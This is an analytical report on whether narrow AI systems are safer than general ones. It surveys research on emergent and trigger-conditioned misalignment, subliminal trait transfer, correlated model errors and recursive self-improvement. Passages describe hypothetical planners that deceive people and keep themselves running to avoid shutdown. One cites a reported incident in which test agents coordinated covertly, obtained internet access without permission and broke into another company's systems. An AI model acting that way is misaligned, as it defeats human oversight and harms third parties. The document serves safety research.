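Some reports overstated how easily developers can fix the problem. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to fix the model and even protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the effect largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They concluded that the phenomenon is brittle, which makes it a poor guide to how any particular model will behave but offers developers little reassurance.

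Most of these datasets contain deliberately bad answers that no honest company would choose for its product, but ordinary specialisation can also make models less safe. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, built one dataset from the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public website and another from the most downvoted. Both produced broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers produced more. In a more practical example, *JMedEthicBench* (2026) scored Qwen3-32B at 6.40 for safety and a medical model fine-tuned from it at 4.85. Medical fine-tuning does not always reduce safety, however. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that it made one family of models safer and several others less safe.

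Diluting bad training data with good data may only hide the misalignment it causes. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed a remark in the prompt about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Similarly, a model trained on a mixture containing 90% insecure code looked almost perfectly safe in ordinary conversation, but gave misaligned answers 25% of the time when the prompt asked it to format its reply like code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the effect.

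This is a particular problem for narrow products. A coding assistant mostly receives inputs that resemble its training data, and those are the inputs most likely to trigger the hidden behaviour. A general safety test could miss it. A fairly clear remedy is to test a specialised model with prompts from its speciality as well as with standard questions.

These experiments mostly produced bad answers to single questions, and none produced a system that secretly pursued a plan. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, described the models as incoherent because they answered well on one attempt and maliciously on the next. Still, the experiments refute the simple version of the first assumption, at least for models that started as general-purpose systems. Changing how such a model does one job may also change how it does others, by an amount nobody can yet predict.

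### The breadth that specialisation leaves behind

Fine-tuning changes which abilities a model tends to use, but doesn't necessarily delete the others. Someone could use a clever prompt or further training to bring out knowledge of chemistry or computer security in a model fine-tuned for legal work.

Developers might try to remove abilities a system doesn't need. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using small neural networks that had learned two families of puzzles. They tried to remove one skill by deleting the neurons that contributed least to the other. A little more training could often partly restore the unwanted skill, because the two skills shared neurons. But when they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections toward zero, they could remove the unwanted skill and could not restore it.

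Language models are harder to divide. The same researchers cut down a small Llama model to specialise in Python code and found that, after retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. They saw no sign of separate "Python" neurons that a developer could keep while discarding the others. They did not measure what the reduced model could still do outside Python, so it is unclear how narrow it became.

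A model trained only on protein sequences has never processed a sentence about crime or politics, so it has no immoral character to amplify and no skill at persuasion to recover. The kind of emergent misalignment that Betley's team found could not occur in it, because that behaviour requires language. For this part of the safety argument, how developers made a system matters more than how narrow its uses are.

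A protein model can still have a wider range of biological abilities than it appears to have. Developers sometimes leave data about dangerous organisms out of its training to keep it from learning harmful skills. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that someone with access to the model may be able to recover those skills through further training or by examining its internal representations. The model's narrowness rules out some dangers that a fine-tuned language model poses, but leaving out the worst data does not make it harmless.

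### Traits that pass between related models

Specialised models with a common ancestor may also influence one another during development. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published this work in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría described the procedure and repeated part of it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

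The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and they discard any reply that contains something other than properly formatted numbers. Next, they fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. Cloud's team also found the effect when the teacher produced code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment.

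In one of the repeat experiments, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of replies after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A statistical test did little better than guessing at telling the two kinds of number lists apart, so a person reading them would be unlikely to notice a difference. But the effect was weaker when the teacher produced chess moves instead of numbers, some animals became less popular after training that should have favoured them, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect.

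Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning depends on the training method and the context. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Transmission was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. One student chose wolves 50.4% of the time when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but 12.9% of the time without them, not far above the original model's 8.9%. These results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile, but they are less reassuring about narrow systems than about AI in general, because LoRA is a common, inexpensive way to specialise a model.

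The common ancestor is important, though perhaps not essential. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers see transmission most consistently between models with the same origin, but it can also occur between different models if the training questions cover enough subjects. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the trait to a single direction in a model's internal activity. This likely explains why ancestry matters, since models with the same origin would share such directions, while unrelated models might represent the same trait differently.

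Traits can also pass between models through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge model score a student model's outputs during training. The student saw nothing the judge wrote, but it still picked up the judge's trait from the scores. They detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model from the student's. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each model in a chain trained the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

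These findings weaken Drexler's hope that people could keep services safe by inspecting the messages between them, since a log containing only numbers might still transmit a preference. But the preference is passed on through training, so two fixed services that only exchange messages would not change each other in this way. The risk is therefore greatest when developers' specialised models generate training data for one another or grade one another's work. Kim and Choi's result suggests that developers can reduce this risk by using a judge from another model family.

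### Different systems with the same mistakes

Using a different model family helps less with ordinary errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The checks that better models provide may therefore be less independent.

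Part of this agreement is harmless, or at least unavoidable. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and capable people also tend to fall for the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of that correlation may also be unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone will make every good forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the cause of the agreement makes little difference to someone relying on several models to catch one another's mistakes.

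The same problem appears in programs that AI agents write. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who collected 48 versions of one program from coding agents running on 23 models. Many of them failed in the same circumstances. If one model writes a program, a second defends it and a third tests it, they may all overlook the same flaw.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as a judge gives weaker models too much credit, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. If one of Drexler's panels of critics used ten systems from ten firms, it might therefore provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

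### What a narrow system could add to a catastrophe

A narrow system that works correctly can also do harm if someone uses it with bad intentions. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wanted to make a biological weapon would need only a model with powerful biological abilities. This is an opinion piece, but its reasoning is sound, because the expert would supply the goal and the general competence, so the model would need neither.

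| Specialised system | What it could contribute | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Biological design | Proposing or comparing changes to biological molecules | Materials, laboratory work, testing and the decision to cause harm |
| Cyber | Finding weaknesses in software and attacking many targets at once | Choosing the targets and purpose, and usually directing the campaign |
| Military | Selecting and attacking targets faster, with less human oversight | Building, arming and deploying the weapons, and setting the rules for their use |

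The last column is less secure for cyber and military systems than for biological ones. A design for an organism does nothing until someone makes it, which is slow, skilled work that can fail at many points. Software can act as soon as it has access to a network. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that autonomous weapons remove human oversight from lethal decisions by design. The difficulty of making organisms may also become less of a barrier as automated laboratories improve.

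Anyone can already obtain many of the biological tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assessed 57 of the most advanced ones and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Developers cannot monitor or take back copies that people run on private computers. A developer that keeps a tool on its own servers can check who is using it and block suspicious requests. The tool is equally narrow in both cases, so narrowness does not determine how easily people can misuse it.

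The general models of 2026 have dangerous biological abilities even without specialised tools, and become more dangerous with them. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tested language models on designing biological mutations, first alone and then with specialised software they could consult repeatedly. The models' average risk score rose from 0.359 to 0.475 with the software. Claude Fable 5 had the largest reported increase, 0.47. The tools helped much less when they did not measure the property the model was trying to improve. The benchmark covers design on a computer, so a high score does not mean that a model could get a dangerous organism made.

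Specialising a general model does not necessarily make it more dangerous than an unspecialised one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to make gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, as capable as possible in biology through further training. The resulting model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed general model o3 on one biological test and worse on all the others. Both models are now old, and the comparison is weak evidence about protein models, which do a different job. But it suggests that broad competence is useful even within a single dangerous field.

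A general model can explain a method, correct a beginner's mistakes and operate a specialised tool, whereas the tool alone is useful mainly to someone who already knows how to use it. Having only narrow biological tools would therefore reduce the number of people able to misuse them, but it would offer little protection against a skilled group, and even less if someone connected the tools to a general model.

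Catastrophe is also a lower threshold than existential risk. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and civilisation can eventually recover. A narrow system could plausibly help people cause harm on that scale through a pandemic, an attack on essential infrastructure or a war. Evidence of that danger does not show that the system could cause extinction or permanent collapse. The second assumption is therefore wrong as people usually state it, but a weaker version still holds, which is that a narrow system is much less likely to end humanity's prospects than to cause a disaster.

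### Illustration: a thousand systems and two safeguards

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 narrow systems and that each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in some period. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus 0.99999 to the thousandth power, or about 1%. Together, the narrow systems are as dangerous as a single general system with a 1% risk, even though each is about a thousand times safer. With a million narrow systems, each with the same individual risk, a catastrophe would be almost certain.

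Suppose that a catastrophe can happen only if two safeguards fail, and that each fails 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). If they always fail together, both fail 1% of the time and the second safeguard adds nothing. In general, if each safeguard fails with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). A correlation of only 0.1 raises the chance that both fail to about 0.11%, eleven times the independent figure. The gap widens with more safeguards, as it did for the ten critics of a deceptive answer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safeguards in which perfect correlation makes total failure a billion times more likely.

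Shared ancestry can give the thousand systems the same flaw, making separate accidents rarer but the worst accident much larger. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% if the systems fail independently. If they always failed together, it would drop to 0.001%, but all thousand would fail at once.

Adding more systems lowers the risk of a disaster that would take several failures to cause, but raises the risk when a single failure is enough. If a dangerous plan has to get past several critics, adding another critic makes the plan less likely to succeed, provided that the new one does not share the others' blind spots. But if one person with one biological design tool could start a pandemic, every additional tool of that kind is another opportunity to start one, even if all the others are safe.

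## Whether a combination of narrow systems is a general agent

The thousand systems in the last illustration never worked together. If they did, they might together be able to do everything a general system can, and they might also pursue goals as an agent would. Either could happen without the other. An economy can produce an airliner, which nobody could build alone, but it has no overall goal. A self-driving car has a goal, its destination, but can do little except drive. The standard threat model requires both broad ability and an open-ended goal, so a collection of narrow systems fits it only if the collection has both.

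In Drexler's model of AI services, a complete collection of services is by definition as capable as a general agent, because it includes a service that can create any service it lacks. His critics mostly disagreed with him about goals rather than ability.

### A planner joined to an executor

Wei Dai worried that someone could connect a few services to make an agent. Rohin Shah answered that connecting bounded services would not produce anything that optimised over the long term. He imagined a plan maker that thinks about a task for an hour and returns a plan, and a plan executor that carries out the next step of a plan in progress. Each has a bounded job, so each counts as a service. Together they could attempt almost anything, but Shah thought they would have no convergent instrumental goals.

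Dai replied with the example of asking the plan maker for a plan to cure cancer. The one-hour limit applies only to the thinking, and the plan might take decades to carry out. The limit does not prevent the plan from including steps that deceive people who might interfere, or even steps that cause human extinction. A person who read the plan could reject it, but Dai was imagining a developer in a hurry who had removed whatever made the plans suitable for people and optimised the planner to write for machines.

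Shah conceded that he had said the wrong thing. He now said that the dangerous subgoals could exist, but that they would be "one level up", in the plan and not in the service that wrote it. He felt this made them easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why.

Later in the exchange he gave a better reason. In the kind of agent Drexler argued against, training has directed the whole system toward one long-term goal, and there may be no separate plan to inspect. If one system makes the plan and another carries it out, people can read the plan before anything happens, or check it with Drexler's predictor of human approval. A bounded predictor would not search for ways to manipulate people, whereas a goal-driven one might do so to make their approval easier to predict.

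Shah's answer holds if the plan includes every step that matters, a competent person has time to read and reject it, and the executor does only what is in the plan. A plan to test ten thousand compounds on tumour cells, with the suppliers, budget and laboratory procedures listed, could meet these conditions.

A vaguer plan would not, because if one step is "obtain regulatory approval", the executor has to work out how, and any deception would happen in that step. Even without deception, work often goes wrong between planning and execution. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) cites a study of AI teams that write software, which attributed three quarters of the failures it analysed to the boundary between planner and coder. Reading the plan may therefore not reliably show what the executor will do.

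Long projects also need new plans as results come in. A plan maker that runs every hour for a year produces 8,760 plans, and nobody will read them all carefully. Each plan could look harmless even if the series as a whole would cause harm that no single plan mentioned. The request to cure cancer would also persist from hour to hour, so the pair would pursue a goal for a year even though neither part worked on anything for longer than an hour. If switching off the pair would prevent the cure, an effective plan might include steps to keep the pair running.

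The answer is also weaker if developers train the two parts together and reward them for the final result. Training would then act on the pair as a whole, and might favour plans that pass inspection even when they should fail it.

Shah showed that people could arrange services in a way that exposes dangerous plans, but not that they would, and the hurried developer Dai describes has no reason to do so. Shah agreed that this was an important point of disagreement and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to settle it.

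### The service that assigns the work

If a collection of services acquires an open-ended goal, the goal is most likely to arise in the overseer. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo accepts that developers can train many services to be naturally bounded and short-sighted, but he doubts this is true of an overseer. A translator's job ends when the text is translated, whereas an overseer has to keep deciding what all the services should do next for as long as there is work.

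Ngo also describes how competition could give a combination of narrow systems an open-ended goal. Suppose a chief executive takes strategic advice from one AI service and uses another to carry out decisions. Once the executive can no longer improve on either service, the company has no reason to keep an executive. The services then merge into a system that both makes decisions and acts on them, and the owners may well tell it to "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models.

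This can happen even if training goes as intended. In Ngo's example, the owners choose the goal themselves and give it to the service best able to pursue it, whereas a hidden aim in a translator would be an accident.

A board could instead give the overseer a production plan and a budget for three months, review the results, and decide whether to issue another plan. This would keep the task bounded but cause some delay. Drexler might also build the overseer from bounded services, as Ngo guessed. But the plan maker and executor were bounded too, and together they could still pursue a goal for a year, so dividing the overseer into parts helps only if its instructions also expire.

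### Rational parts and an irrational whole

Much of the classic argument about AI risk concerns utility-maximizing agents, which give every outcome a score, called its utility, and choose the action with the highest expected score. In "A system of AI services is not equivalent to a utility maximizing agent", a chapter of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argues that a group of such agents need not behave like a single one.

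Voting is a simple example. Three AI services advise a hospital on how to spend a grant, and each has a consistent ranking of the options.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scanner | Ward | Laboratory |
| B | Ward | Laboratory | Scanner |
| C | Laboratory | Scanner | Ward |

A and C prefer the scanner to the ward, A and B prefer the ward to the laboratory, and B and C prefer the laboratory to the scanner. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores could represent them. Whichever option the hospital chose, two of its three advisers would vote to replace it with another.

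A group can also miss opportunities that a single agent would take. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, uses a game in which two players each choose to go or defer. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gains 3. If only one goes, that player gains 6 and the other gains 2. An agent that controlled both players would always send exactly one, for an average of 4 each. Two separate players with no way to agree on who goes each go half the time in equilibrium and average only 2.5.

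Drexler is right, then, that consistent parts do not guarantee a consistent whole. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a divided group is most likely to agree on convergent instrumental goals. The hospital's advisers disagree about how to spend the grant, but all three options cost money, so they would vote unanimously for a larger grant. They would probably also agree that nobody should switch them off before the hospital had spent the money.

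### Firms as group agents

Companies are the best evidence that a collection can pursue goals. A firm can work toward the same objective for decades, even after everyone who chose it has left. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could form group agents in the same way. It draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that a group agent may have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members. Such a group could carry out strategies that no member could manage alone, as a research institution does.

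Firms avoid endless votes with rules about who decides, in what order, and how long a decision stands. Suppose the hospital's advisers get a chair, who holds one vote between the scanner and the ward and another between the winner and the laboratory. The scanner wins the first vote and the laboratory wins the second, which is final. If the chair instead starts with the ward and the laboratory, the scanner wins in the end. The rules make the group consistent, but they also let the chair choose the outcome by setting the order of the votes. In a collection of AI services, the overseer would probably have that power.

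Some features of software could make AI groups more unified than firms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that their members might be copies of a single agent and could exchange information extremely quickly. Tomašev and colleagues add that one coordinator could deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. Employees can also restrain a firm by refusing orders or reporting crimes, and a firm that replaced them with obedient services would lose that restraint.

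These features fit a team of copies under one owner much better than they fit specialised services from many competing companies. Those services would resemble a market, where prices combine what the participants know and lead to results that nobody planned. A market can do more than any of its members can, even if they share no goal. Whether a collection of narrow systems becomes an agent therefore depends heavily on who owns the parts and how they make decisions.

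### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and his colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are mainly concerned with ability. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general ability may first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which is general alone. They illustrate this with a financial report that four agents produce together:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work and asks Agent B for data.
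2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends in the figures.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce a financial analysis although no member has all the necessary skills. To do so, the agents must find one another and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore emphasize shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate. They suggest that spreading these protocols could contribute as much to general ability as improving the agents' own skills. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult, but it could grow faster than the safeguards around it if connecting them becomes almost effortless.

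A network of agents might gain general ability gradually, as agents with new skills join. It could also gain it suddenly, when a person or an automated process introduces an orchestrator that is much better at dividing tasks and choosing agents for them. The network might not need an orchestrator if agents buy skills from one another. People could also supply missing skills. If the network set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

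The financial report illustrates the division of labour well, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The system's designer knew in advance which skills the job required, whereas a general system must also handle jobs that nobody prepared it for. A single modern agent can also search, read filings and run code. When the paper appeared, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models now often complete ones that take a day or more, so it is less clear that a network would become general before a single model did.

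A network has no release date, and nobody can test it as they would test a new model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs of general ability:

- The network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete become more complex.
- New combinations of agents produce new abilities at a faster rate.
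- Stable clusters of agents form and exchange large amounts of information, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

There may be no definite moment when a network of narrow systems becomes generally intelligent, in which case trends would be more informative than a threshold. Collecting the evidence would still be difficult. Someone would have to test each system separately to know what the network had added, and would need records from every company involved. A cluster of closely interacting systems is weak evidence by itself, since a busy payment system would probably produce one too. These signs are also evidence only of ability, so a network could show all of them without pursuing any goal of its own.

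Tomašev and colleagues see one advantage in a network of agents, because people may find it easier to regulate transactions between agents than to align the hidden reasoning of a single system. Their argument resembles Shah's point about plans and has a similar weakness. They warn that a capable network could generate too many interactions for human reviewers to check.

### A transition that tests of single agents would miss

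Puelma Touzel, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, has proposed a mechanism by which a network could change suddenly. The model uses the game of going and deferring. Each agent carries a summary of its past choices. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of the difference between their records. The one that appears to have gone more often goes again, and the other defers. These choices update their records, so a small accidental difference can grow into a lasting division of roles. Once the roles are established, the agents earn an average of close to 4 per encounter, up from about 2.5.

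The outcome depends on the loop gain, which is the product of how long the records last, how well agents draw conclusions from them, how clearly agents can read one another, and how strong the shared conventions behind the roles are. Differences between agents fade if the gain is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. As a rough analogy, a difference multiplied by 0.9 each round falls to 12% of its original size after twenty rounds, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows to almost seven times its original size.

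Because the factors multiply, a company running the network could raise the gain above 1 without changing any agent. Halving the error with which agents read one another doubles the gain, which would raise a population's gain from 0.6 to 1.2. Each agent would score the same as before on an individual test, but the population would behave very differently.

If the agents are below a certain level of competence, the roles do not form, however well the agents are coordinated. Above that level, the pattern in which roles appear depends on the relative strength of the conventions. If the conventions are equally strong, all the roles appear at once, without warning. If their strengths differ, the roles may appear one at a time, or one may appear long before the others, so a period without new roles does not prove that the process has finished. An observer could forecast the pattern from small variations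 in the agents' records, but only with access to those records and enough time before the change. The companies that hold the records have little incentive to share them.

The model is mathematical, and its simulated agents are far simpler than language models. It explains how agents come to take complementary roles, such as coder and reviewer, but taking such roles falls far short of general intelligence. The connection to patchwork AGI is Puelma Touzel's interpretation. The result is best read as showing that testing agents one by one could miss an important change, and it gives little reason to expect general ability to arise this way.

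Some evidence from real language models suggests that coordination can change while the agents stay the same. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Riedl in which groups of agents tried to match a target number. The agents could not see one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the group's result was too high or too low. Ordinary groups showed little coordinated alignment. When Riedl prompted the agents to think about one another, the group's behaviour became much more stable. Performance improved only when the agents worked toward the same result and contributed in different ways.

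Simply adding agents does not have this effect. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) found that capable models in large agent societies wrote fluent posts but tended to produce parallel monologues and did not sustain discussions among several participants.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will operate in practice and letting them interact for many rounds in a sandbox. A company can do this with its own agents, but it is much harder for an open network, where no one controls all the members and new ones may join after the test.

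### What teams of agents gain and lose

Experiments on the abilities of AI teams have had mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and a final step joined their answers. In the other three, they reported to an orchestrator, debated with one another, or did both. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budgets the same.

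| Task | Success rate of single agents | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

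The changes are relative, so the best teams in financial analysis raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

The logs help explain the extremes. Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can do separately. One agent could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations, before an orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, although both facts were immediately available, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

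Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once single agents succeeded on about 45% of tasks. The table fits this only loosely, since single agents were well above that level on office work and teams still did a little better. If the pattern holds, however, teams will be worthwhile on fewer tasks as models improve.

Orchestrators seemed to limit the spread of mistakes. By a measure based on the extra work in the logs, errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams of independent agents and 4.4 in teams with an orchestrator. The effect on results was much smaller, as teams failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The study used models that are now old, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only 20 tasks for each combination in the software and command-line tests.

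Many other studies make teams look better than they are by giving them more computing power than the single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see how much this mattered. A fairer comparison is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Of 123 cases in which a team had beaten a single attempt, 53 showed no advantage over repeated attempts. In one of the studies, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt, but a vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time.

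Tran and Kiela reached a similar conclusion in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same reasoning budget for questions that require linking several facts. The single agents did as well or better, except when the researchers sufficiently impaired their ability to use the information they were given. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) found both gains and losses when it tested seven arrangements on ten sets of tasks with GPT-4.1.

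Information theory partly explains these results. If every agent receives the same evidence, discussion cannot add to it, although it may help the agents use it. Agents with different evidence can together answer questions that none could answer alone. Suppose three agents each see one randomly chosen digit, either 0 or 1, and must say whether the sum of the three digits is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three together can always answer correctly. They still have to share and combine the evidence successfully. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for four-choice questions among agents running on an open model, their answers after debate were less accurate than random guessing.

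The study by Kim and colleagues provides limited evidence about narrow systems, because each team consisted of copies of one general model with the same tools and so had few complementary skills to combine. A chemistry model and a legal model might gain more from working together. But combining their work might also be harder, because each may be unable to interpret the other's output, whereas a general model can interpret the output of its copies.

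Larger teams also take more work to coordinate. In web-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent had to process the least text in teams of about eight. As teams grew beyond that, both the amount per agent and the total rose.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the most impressive result in favour of dividing work, in which Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single-step subtasks. No single agent has come close to doing this. An agent that made one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 steps would average a hundred over the whole task. Each subtask was about as narrow as a task can be, so very narrow jobs can add up to an extremely long project, at least when someone knows how to divide it.

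## How a collection of systems could improve itself

AI research is a very long project, but people already know how to divide it into specialised jobs. At a large AI company, one engineer may filter training data while another makes a program run faster on a particular chip, and neither could easily do the other's job. If specialised AI systems took over all these jobs, together they would build better AI systems, including better versions of themselves. The collection would improve itself recursively, even though no single system in it did. This could happen whether or not the collection had goals of its own.

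### The tasks of AI research

| Task | What a specialised system would do | What it would pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Propose changes to a model's design or training and predict which will work | Ranked proposals |
| Data | Collect, filter and write training examples | A training set |
| Code | Turn a proposal into a working program and make it faster | A program to test |
| Experiments | Choose and carry out small trial runs | Measurements |
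| Evaluation | Write tests, score results and look for mistakes | A decision about which changes to keep |
| Training | Use those changes in a full-sized run | A new model |
| Chip design | Find circuits that run such models faster | More computing power for later rounds |

Suppose the ideas system proposes a way for a language model to refer back to earlier text using less computation. The coding system writes the program, and the experiment system trains ten small models with the change and ten without it. The evaluation system finds that the changed models reach the same quality with 5% less computation, so the training system uses the change in the next full-sized model. That model then replaces the older one inside the ideas and coding systems. The next round starts with better proposals and needs less computation, although no system has altered itself.

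Developers were already using some of these systems when Drexler published his report in 2019, to search for network designs and training settings and to help build training sets. Chan, Winter and colleagues give more recent examples in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). AI systems are sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. One automated pipeline proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

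Some improvements can contribute to further AI research much sooner than others. A company can use a better training method in its own research almost immediately, but new chips and data centres take years to build. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on software and ask what would happen if the stock of chips stayed roughly constant.

### Drexler's direct path

I. J. Good's argument needed only a machine that surpassed people at designing machines. Drexler divides even that ability into separate tasks. He argues that automating the tasks of AI research one at a time is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that agents that transform themselves have no natural role in it.

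One of his reasons is that the agent would be harder to build, a claim he softened in 2023. Its builders would have to integrate the research tools tightly and make the combined system act autonomously, which would add work without improving the research.

Drexler's other reason is that a system that could improve itself would have to be good at building AI before it became good enough at everything else to seize power. Developers could use that skill in ordinary research, where they can test and replace each part, and would have little reason to confine it to an agent.

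Drexler thinks this path is easier to control. Basic research produces algorithms and training methods, which have no effect on the world until someone uses them to build an application. He therefore expects basic research to run quickly with little human involvement, while people closely guide the applications.

That separation has been hard to maintain, because research includes testing systems that can act. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete computer-security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

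Drexler's argument also weakens the case for relying on narrow systems, because if he is right, a world that never built a general agent could still have an intelligence explosion. He warns that people who think such an explosion requires a self-improving agent may become complacent.

### The closure condition

A collection can keep improving without people only if its members can do every task needed to produce the next round of improvements, or can build a system that does. This is the closure condition. The collection has to include Drexler's service of making new services, because research keeps creating new tasks. For example, when language models began to reason at length in writing, researchers needed new tests for that reasoning. A collection with a fixed set of tests might keep raising its scores long after the tests had stopped measuring anything useful.

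Drexler argues that AI could meet the condition. If AI can automate any given set of human tasks, he writes, it can automate any AI research task and, "in the limit", all of them. This is plausible, but the limit could be a long way off, and a collection of systems that can automate 95% of the tasks does not yet meet the condition.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the approach to this limit. It treats research tasks as complements, so doing more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another, and it assumes that some share of the tasks can be done only by people. A 1% improvement in AI technology raises the research output per unit of computing power by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. If μ is 0.5 and the share starts at 20%, it falls to about 14% when the technology level doubles and to 10% when it doubles again. The share keeps shrinking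 but never reaches zero, so the need for human work could slow the process for a long time.

The condition also depends on which resources the collection already has. A collection that only improves software can use existing chips and electricity, but one that also had to make more chips would need to do the manufacturing, construction and repair itself or pay people to do them.

Even a collection that met the condition might not cause the explosion that Good expected. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress could still slow if each improvement were harder to find than the one before.

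### AlphaEvolve

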